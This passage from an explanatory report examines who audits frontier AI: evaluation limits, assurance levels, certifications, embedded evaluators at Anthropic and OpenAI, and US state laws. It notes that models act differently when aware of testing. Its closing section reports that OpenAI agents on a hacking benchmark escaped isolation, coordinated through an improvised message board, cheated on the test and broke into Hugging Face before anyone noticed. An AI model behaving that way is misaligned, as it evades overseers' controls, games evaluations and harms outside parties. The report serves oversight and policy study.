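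Governments also have evaluators, and Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to an international network of them called NAAIMES. In July 2026 the network published its first guidance for outside evaluators (AISI, 2026). The guidance covers only automated tests that somebody else has already designed (NAAIMES, 2026). The network expects new evaluators to start with these tests, most of which measure what a model can do, for example with multiple-choice questions. Running them is a reasonable way to start training people, but it is very different from investigating a company.

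### Testing a model and auditing a company

OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of GPT-5 and let them apply their own methods. The teams examined whether the model could work autonomously for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work or attack computer systems, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, recommends such testers in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) because they can confirm a company's results, bring a separate method and supply expertise that the company lacks.

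Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help anyone make a dangerous virus. A tester might send the model 3,000 requests for help, worded in different ways, and find that it refuses every time. This is good evidence, but it doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. With 95% confidence:

*highest failure rate consistent with no failures in n tests ≈ 3 ÷ n*

After 3,000 tests, the model could therefore still fail once in every 1,000 attempts. If people made a million such requests, it might help with as many as 1,000 of them. The formula also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests and that the model behaves the same way in both settings. The second assumption is doubtful. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier work with OpenAI that showed how models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour.

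An auditor would start from the same claim but ask about the company. Did the tester receive the version customers use? Can employees use a version without the safeguards? Who decides what happens after a bad result, and has a manager ever overruled that person? Could someone steal the model and remove its safeguards? The auditor would need documents, interviews and access to internal systems to answer these questions, because more prompts to the model would not help.

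Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model, and only 3% target the full system in which it operates. They searched for audits that examine how AI systems fit together with other components and with their surroundings, and found that 58 of 4,259 documents qualified.

| Among the 58 documents | Share |
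|---|---|
| Propose or conceptualise a method of auditing, rather than applying an existing one | 65.5% |
| Concern healthcare | 34.5% |
| Cover general-purpose, generative or multi-modal AI (which handles several kinds of data, such as text and images) | 29.3% |
| Concern hiring | 12.1% |

Davis and her co-authors compared these AI audits with audits in aerospace, which require independent external auditors, a traceable process based on a standard, and tests of the whole system where the whole system could fail. They found large gaps between the two. The 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches, including scorecards, simulations and mobile applications. Most people in the field are still inventing methods, and they have not yet agreed on the body of knowledge that a profession needs.

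The review's searches took place in November 2024 and left out standards from ISO, the international standards organisation, and the IEEE. They also covered only audits of how systems fit together, so the results provide little information about how METR or Apollo work today.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for the occupation. It defines an audit as using non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would include models that a company uses only internally, because those can also cause harm.

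People who read an audit report need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show this.

| Level | What the auditor can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about particular systems, with heavy reliance on what the company says | The best current practice, recommended as a minimum for developers of the most capable AI |
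| AAL-2 | Conclusions about risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Broader conclusions that take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | A finding that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The forged records at McKesson show why the top level matters. An AI company could in principle show an evaluator a safer model than the one its own staff use, or leave a bad test result out of the files. An auditor at the lower levels might catch this but could not rule it out.

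Brundage and colleagues also want each audit report to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire automatically when those conditions change, for example when the company alters the model. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as management, return after serious incidents or new releases, and continuously monitor fast-changing systems. This would make it harder to rely on an outdated pass, as people did with payment card assessments.

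Two of their proposals would begin to turn the occupation into a profession. The first is an accreditation programme for auditors, with tiers and separate endorsements for specialties. An organisation might qualify to test for biological risks without qualifying to judge a company's management. The second is an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could punish bad auditors, including by revoking their accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. The two proposals depend on each other, because auditors would have little reason to be strict if nobody lost their accreditation.

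The comparison with the PCAOB may overstate what inspections of AI auditors could achieve, because PCAOB inspectors can apply detailed auditing standards and AI auditing has few. An inspector could check that an AI auditor ran the tests it described, but might not be able to tell whether they were the right tests. Brundage and colleagues recognise part of this problem and list high-quality standards among the most urgent challenges. They also warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

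The paper's many authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions (formerly Underwriters Laboratories). Their experience makes the proposals more practical. Some of their employers would also gain from a rule requiring frontier developers to hire accredited auditors, which is the motive Larson would have looked for. But the paper also proposes measures that would restrict auditors, such as waiting periods before people move between auditing and AI companies.

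### Certificates and associations

Some practitioners wanted a profession before these proposals appeared. In December 2023, academics and the heads of several auditing firms launched the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported that the association planned a code of conduct, training courses and eventually a certificate. Shea Brown, one of its founders, who runs an auditing company, said everyone was talking about standards while overlooking the people who would apply them.

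The founders wanted auditors to answer only to the public or a regulator and to have no financial ties to the companies they examined. That would be difficult for firms that work for those companies. The founders also wanted audits to consider how people use a system. Semafor gives the example of an algorithm that predicted when patients should leave care. It was meant only as a guideline, but an insurer allegedly pressed its staff to follow it strictly. An auditor who tested only the algorithm's accuracy would miss harm caused by using it this way.

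Older associations added AI certificates to the ones they already sold. The IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, offers one in AI governance, with an examination on subjects such as AI law and risk management. ISACA, an association for people who audit computer systems, offers one in AI auditing to people who already hold a recognised audit credential. Neither certificate is required to do the work. As with the CISSP, an examination can show that someone knows the rules and vocabulary, but it is a poor test of whether they could find a deceptive model.

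Two international standards apply to organisations. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how a company manages AI, such as written policies, clear responsibilities and regular risk assessments. A private certification body examines the company and issues the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for these certification bodies. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a process for handling risks. A company that follows its process may still release a dangerous model, since the standard sets no requirements for how capable or safe a model must be.

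The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has taken another approach by setting a standard for the relationship between an evaluator and a developer. The standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an evaluation. In September 2026 the Forum also published an open letter. According to DoNews' *AI评估机构论坛发布第三方风险评估最低标准* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese summary, the letter asked that evaluators have the same access as employees, a direct line to the company's board, freedom to publish, and legal protection from retaliation. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* appears to describe the same letter, with more than 200 signatories. They also wanted evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, and companies to admit several evaluators instead of one.

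| Scheme | What it examines | Who uses or recognises it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Association of Algorithmic Auditors | Nothing at its launch, when certification was still a plan | Its members | No certificate existed at the launch |
| IAPP certificate in AI governance | A person's knowledge | Employers | IAPP |
| ISACA certificate in AI auditing | An experienced auditor's knowledge | Employers and audit firms | ISACA |
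| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A company's management of AI | Customers and business partners | The certification body |
| Accreditation using ISO/IEC 42006 | A certification body | Companies that want a credible certificate | The accreditation body |
| AEF-1 | The conditions of one evaluation | Evaluators that adopt it, such as Transluce | Nobody, since it is not a certificate |

Most holders would lose little if their certificates were withdrawn. A person who lost the IAPP or ISACA certificate could still evaluate models, and a company that lost its ISO certificate could still build them. The certificates also have no visible role in the best-known work. Anthropic does not include a credential in its list of the four things an evaluator needs, which are expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish.

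One reason is that the work needs many kinds of knowledge. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, say that a proper evaluation may need experts on privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and that auditors should also study the incentives inside a company. No single examination could cover all of this. Brundage and colleagues propose specialty endorsements, which are more promising because a team could combine people with different endorsements.

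### Paying in money and paying in access

The Gujarat experiment and the history of the rating agencies gave reasons to worry about examiners who depend on the companies they examine. AI evaluators have tried to avoid the most obvious form of dependence, which is payment by the company. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its part in investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Transluce is taking none for its current work at OpenAI, although OpenAI supplies the computing power and office space. Anthropic, however, pays Accenture directly. CNBC reports that Anthropic said it did this because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

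An evaluator that refuses a company's money still needs its permission to access its models. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that she hears evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand, and she wrote a law on the subject, but the incentive is easy to see. An evaluator without access to the newest models has little to publish, and its donors may lose interest. A harsh report could therefore hurt a nonprofit almost as much as it would hurt a paid auditor.

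Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. An evaluator paid from this fund could criticise a developer without losing its income, but the developer could still refuse it access next time, as long as developers choose their evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that experts have raised this concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI.

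However, companies now admit evaluators by choice, and a law forcing them to do so might make them cooperate less well. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is done only to meet a legal requirement, which makes deeper changes harder for assessors to achieve. Bauer-Kahan warns that companies may also stage tests just to reassure the public, and says strong legal requirements can prevent this.

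### Anthropic lets METR in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea and on 12 September promised "employee-like access". At the White House on 29 September, both companies signed a voluntary accord that encouraged them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

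Negotiating the details was harder. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. A trade secret can also be evidence of danger. A description of how a company trained its model, for example, might help a competitor copy the model and also explain why it learned to deceive people.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an agreement with METR. METR's team received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Employees may otherwise share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso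 de empleado* (2026).

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Otherwise, readers could not tell whether the missing information was a trade secret or an embarrassing fact.

Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

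Anthropic compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because METR's position depends on an agreement with the company, while bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers and a bank cannot end the arrangement if it dislikes their conclusions. Long stays inside a company may also make evaluators more sympathetic to it, as Bazerman and his co-authors thought happened to accountants.

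### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated company policies "on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so talking to evaluators was part of his job. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that the company would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was completing contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to placing them inside the company.

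No outsider has published evidence that would settle the dispute. Both sides have an interest in their version, and both versions may be partly true, because an employee who tells an evaluator something important about safety could also break a confidentiality rule. The dispute shows why the rules for such conversations need to exist before the evaluators arrive. If employees have to guess what they may discuss, the cautious ones will say nothing, whatever the company intended. Anthropic's published terms let employees work out in advance which subjects are forbidden.

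### What OpenAI signed in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Readers can compare the published terms for Apollo and Transluce with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
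|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Contact with staff | Much like a colleague's | People whom OpenAI has approved; the company must know before substantive talks with others | People whom OpenAI has approved |
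| Main limits on publication | Removal of information in narrow, predefined categories | Removal of confidential information; restrictions on using what employees say | Removal of non-public information; no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

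Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually frank account of the pilot's limits. It states that the team's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on every request for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce also may not publish results about internal models. This is probably the most serious restriction, because a company may use its most capable model for months before the public sees it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so at least one body above the company's management can read the unpublished results.

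METR's part is less settled. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. OpenAI says a second assessment, of the systems that monitor its models, is only preliminarily agreed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

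Goodfire's work for OpenAI is hardly an audit. Its researchers will help OpenAI's staff monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour, and its findings are mainly for those staff. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make the models safer, but an organisation that helps correct a model should not also certify it.

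Critics said that none of this matched Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argued that an independent investigation would not let the company choose whom the investigators could interview.

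OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. The company also has a legitimate reason to be careful, because evaluators are attractive targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but an evaluator with a frontier developer's training code would have much more to lose.

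These security concerns justify vetting the evaluators, making them work on company computers and keeping some material on site. They are a weaker reason to limit which employees evaluators may question once those controls are in place. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not agreed on the details.

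## Laws that decide who may audit AI

New York City required audits of some AI systems before anyone had settled who was qualified to do them. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

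The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone who can judge impartially, had no part in building or using the tool, and has no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. They set no examination and create no register. The main calculation is simple:

*impact ratio = share of a group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most-selected group*

If a tool recommends 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for possible discrimination in American employment cases. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a lower one can keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

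In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only to tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not cover them.

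In 2025, New York's state comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Many employers never hired an auditor, so better-qualified auditors would not have solved this problem. But *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study led by Lara Groves, found that the law defined "independent auditor" so vaguely that auditors and their clients had to work out the meaning themselves.

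### Illinois requires the audit but not a licence

The Illinois law of July 2026 gives companies much less discretion to decide that they are exempt. It covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each developer must hire a third party for a yearly audit from January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets this definition, whichever is later.

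The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer's central duty is to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a certain limit. An auditor could report that the developer skipped a test or released a model above the limit, but might have no violation to report if the developer had set the limit far too high.

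According to Skadden, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, allowed an auditor to show this competence through experience employing or contracting with experts in the field. A large accounting firm might therefore qualify by hiring a few specialists.

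Under the same version, neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay the auditor, but not on terms that depended on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents, although the developer could require that they be read on its premises and could restrict note-taking. A lead auditor would sign the report, as an engineer seals a drawing, and the developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

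The Malackowskis, whose company sells AI assurance, ask in The Korea Times who could audit AI. Accounting firms know how to check a company against written controls but would have to add knowledge of frontier models to their methods. Evaluation organisations have that knowledge but mostly test models and do not certify compliance. Many also have research relationships with developers, which the Malackowskis say the law forbids for auditors.

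That last claim probably goes too far, because the engrossed text prohibited a financial interest and did not mention research. But what counts as a financial interest is still unclear. METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A court might treat those credits as a working expense, or as something valuable that METR would not want to lose.

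No Illinois body admits auditors or can expel a bad one. The state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. A developer that hired a lenient auditor would risk little unless the attorney general could show the auditor failed the competence or independence test.

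### California regulates auditors but does not require audits

An early version of California's 2025 law on frontier AI required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires any company to hire one.

From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" unless they are on a register created by AB 1405. A covered audit is one that examines the controls or processes a company needs to comply with state law. A test of how well a model can hack would probably not count unless it were part of such an audit, so some evaluators could keep working without registering.

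To register, an auditor gives the state's Government Operations Agency its contact details, its certifications, a description of its services and a written operating procedure. It does not have to pass an examination. Mondaq sets out the duties that follow:

- The auditor must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.
- It must tell the agency within 90 days if its published information changes materially.
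- It may not audit its own earlier work, or any company in which it has an interest likely to affect its judgement.
- It may not assign someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at that company in the previous 12 months.

The last rule is a cooling-off period. For example, a safety manager who left OpenAI in March could not join an audit of the same safety programme that autumn. Auditors also may not negotiate for or accept a job with a company while they are helping to audit it, according to CalMatters. The 2025 version of the bill also required a 12-month wait after the audit.

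The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Once registration becomes compulsory, removal will work much like losing a licence, even though auditors can register without proving their skill. The law treats certified public accountants in good standing as meeting some of the independence and reporting rules, and the state accountancy board coordinates enforcement against them. In Abbott's terms, accountants have gained an early foothold in the jurisdiction of AI auditing.

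SB 813 adds an optional higher tier. The agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which must show that they can assess the risks of AI systems and explain the measurements behind their assessments. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether an auditor has enough technical staff and can reach conclusions without the assessed company controlling them. An IVO may charge that company "reasonable market rates" if the fee does not depend on the findings.

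The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. An IVO that lost its designation could apparently still conduct covered audits as an ordinary registered auditor, since the designation is only an additional credential.

The bill was once much more ambitious, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces its several versions. Under the first, the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models for three years at a time. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise. Later versions dropped that presumption and proposed a state commission to set safety standards. Legislators then dropped the commission too. In the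 final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour, but nobody yet knows how much weight they will give it.

The industry objected to AB 1405 partly because of its timing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) quotes the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, as saying that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' conduct and enough resources. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, argued that a law could help create these things, along with a new professional sector. The Alliance's argument is good against compulsory audits but weaker against AB 1405, which sets some of the conduct rules that the Alliance said were missing. The agency estimated that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a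 year under the 2025 version of the bill, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

Another new law, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to obtain independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). This may give registered auditors some work.

### The executive order and the November report

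Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. SB 813 had given the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs, and the order moved the deadline to 1 May 2027. It also brought forward the opening of the auditors' register, but Mondaq gives two dates for this, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

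The order also told the agency to consult experts on stronger rules. Two ideas were to place IVOs permanently inside frontier developers and to have IVOs verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers already file under state law, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. It recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Required testing would guarantee demand for auditors, which SB 813 and AB 1405 do not do.

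The report also proposes turning the IVO designation into a licence. The state could revoke it if an organisation lost its independence or technical expertise, CalMatters reported. The report recommends that officials consider assigning auditors to developers, rather than letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

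Assigning auditors to companies would reduce the auditors' fear of losing the next contract. The state would still need to check the quality of their work, which in Gujarat required repeat measurements.

A less prominent proposal would fund CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. The surcharge would be a modest tax on developers if audits were compulsory, but while audits remain voluntary, it would make companies slightly less likely to buy one.

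The report covers only catastrophic risks, not harms such as discrimination and threats to children's mental health. Its co-authors argue that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to evaluate models for those harms later.

None of these recommendations is law. Legislators returned to Sacramento on 7 December and could propose new bills from that day. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly, but the part of his statement that CalMatters quoted was about incident reporting and emergency shutdowns, not auditors.

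### Europe and Washington

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on "notified bodies", a type of organisation that already certifies medical devices and machinery. National authorities approve these bodies, check their competence and independence, and can suspend or withdraw the approval. Most AI systems do not need assessment by a notified body, and developers can assess many high-risk systems themselves, including most of those used in hiring or education. Outside assessment is required mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them but do not need a notified body to certify the result.

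The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce the accord, so a company that chose a weak auditor, or none, would face embarrassment at most.

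The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called in September for a committee vote, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A federal law could also affect Illinois, because the engrossed Illinois bill let the state accept compliance with a federal regime instead of its own, but only if the federal audits were at least substantially equivalent.

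| Law or proposal | Who must be audited | Who may audit | Who can remove an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring tools | Anyone who meets the independence test | Nobody |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The largest frontier developers, from 2028 | A third party with demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the developer | Nobody |
| California, AB 1405 | Nobody under this law | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | The Government Operations Agency |
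| California, SB 813 | Nobody under this law | IVOs, as an optional higher tier | The agency, which can end the designation |
| California's November report (not law) | AI developers | Licensed IVOs, perhaps assigned by the state | The state |
| EU AI Act | Makers of some high-risk systems | Notified bodies | National authorities |
| White House accord | Nobody by law; six companies made promises | No legal test | Nobody |

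Illinois requires AI developers to be audited but has no way to remove an auditor, while California can remove auditors from its register but doesn't require audits. A developer covered by both states' laws could meet Illinois's requirement by using an auditor California had removed, unless Illinois decided that the removal showed a lack of competence.

### Should private verifiers compete for clients?

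SB 813 draws on an idea called a regulatory market, which Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who later advised on California's November report, and Jack Clark of Anthropic set out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private organisations to achieve it. Companies must buy oversight from one of these organisations but can choose which. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any organisation whose clients do too much harm.

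Suppose the state decides that customer-service AI may reveal private information in no more than one conversation in 100,000. One verifier might test this with simulated customers, and another might monitor real conversations. The state would not need to know in advance which method was better, because it could measure how often information leaked. If the second method worked as well and cost half as much, the verifier using it would win clients and its competitors would have to improve.

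Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, supports a similar system in which developers opt in and get some protection from lawsuits. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that independent verifiers could "insulate the facts" from political decisions. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* makes a more practical case, drawing on interviews with people who do the work. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation start-up, says she has to help every client define a good result. Shea Brown, the auditor who co-founded the algorithmic auditors' association, says that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate" and that he would build accreditation first. Fathom also wants clearer rules on who pays when an approved system causes harm, because open-ended liability discourages people from becoming evaluators and gives insurers little basis for setting prices.

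Scholl compares these verifiers to credit rating agencies. He also doubts that facts can be separated from politics, since evidence that vaccines are safe has not stopped political fights over them. Customers will not reliably demand strict oversight either. Someone buying a building wants it to meet a strict fire code because they could lose it in a fire, but some buyers of AI would see light oversight as an advantage, since much of the harm would fall on other people.

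The fee may be a smaller problem than the delay. In an invented example, two licensed verifiers both meet the state's minimum standard. One charges $2 million and takes three weeks, and the other charges $5 million, takes ten weeks and finds more faults. If each week of delay costs the developer $10 million in sales, the quick verifier costs it $32 million in total and the careful one $105 million. Fees account for only $3 million of that $73 million difference, so paying both verifiers from a pooled fund would leave most of the incentive to choose the quick one. State assignment would remove the choice, but it would also reduce competition, which Scholl objects to.

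The state might also take too long to notice a bad verifier. Suppose a careful one approves 20 models a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one approves models that are five times as dangerous. The chance that a verifier still has a clean record after five years, or 100 models, is:

*careful: 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%; careless: 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%*

Leaks of private information are frequent enough for the state to compare verifiers by results, much as Hartford could compare boiler explosions with its inspection records. When disasters are rare, a careless verifier would probably look as good as a careful one, so the state would have to judge verifiers' methods directly and would need its own experts to do so. Hadfield and Clark's proposal is therefore more convincing for common harms than for the catastrophic ones that the November report addresses.

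SB 813 does not require developers to use a verifier and promises them little protection if they do. Fathom's version depended on that protection to attract developers, so SB 813 is only a partial test of the idea.

Some industry leaders now want stricter rules. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared frontier AI to aircraft and proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The government could block the release of a model that failed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Private organisations would still do much of the testing, but developers could no longer ignore a bad result.

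Public evaluators would go further and run the tests themselves. They have no clients to lose, and a law could give them access that a company could not withdraw. The salaried steamboat inspectors introduced by an 1852 law did better than their fee-paid predecessors, though the law made other changes too. But governments struggle to match the salaries companies pay AI experts. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1405 supported private auditors partly because the state had limited resources and expertise. Public evaluators also depend on politicians, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did.

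A government could instead employ a small team to repeat a sample of private auditors' tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The team would need far fewer experts than a full public inspectorate, and the state could use its results to justify removing a careless auditor before a disaster. SB 813 does not provide for repeat tests. AB 1405 lets the agency investigate alleged violations, but only after someone suspects an auditor.

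## Who investigated the AI incidents of 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

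OpenAI had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and each other. The agents got around both restrictions, worked together through an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents had obtained limited private data and login details for the company's messaging platform.

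Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, as OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement. OpenAI's monitoring did not lead it to the agents until 19 July, six days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that, according to an OpenAI conference talk, OpenAI realised its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

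There had been earlier chances to catch the problem. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during training, and agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. When the agents' activity crashed a shared piece of software on 4 July, the people leading the response did not know how significant that team's observations were. They repaired the software and the tests resumed. United's warning about the ridge at Mount Weather similarly never reached TWA's pilots in 1974, though that failure was between two companies rather than within one.

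### Incidents at Anthropic and on government websites

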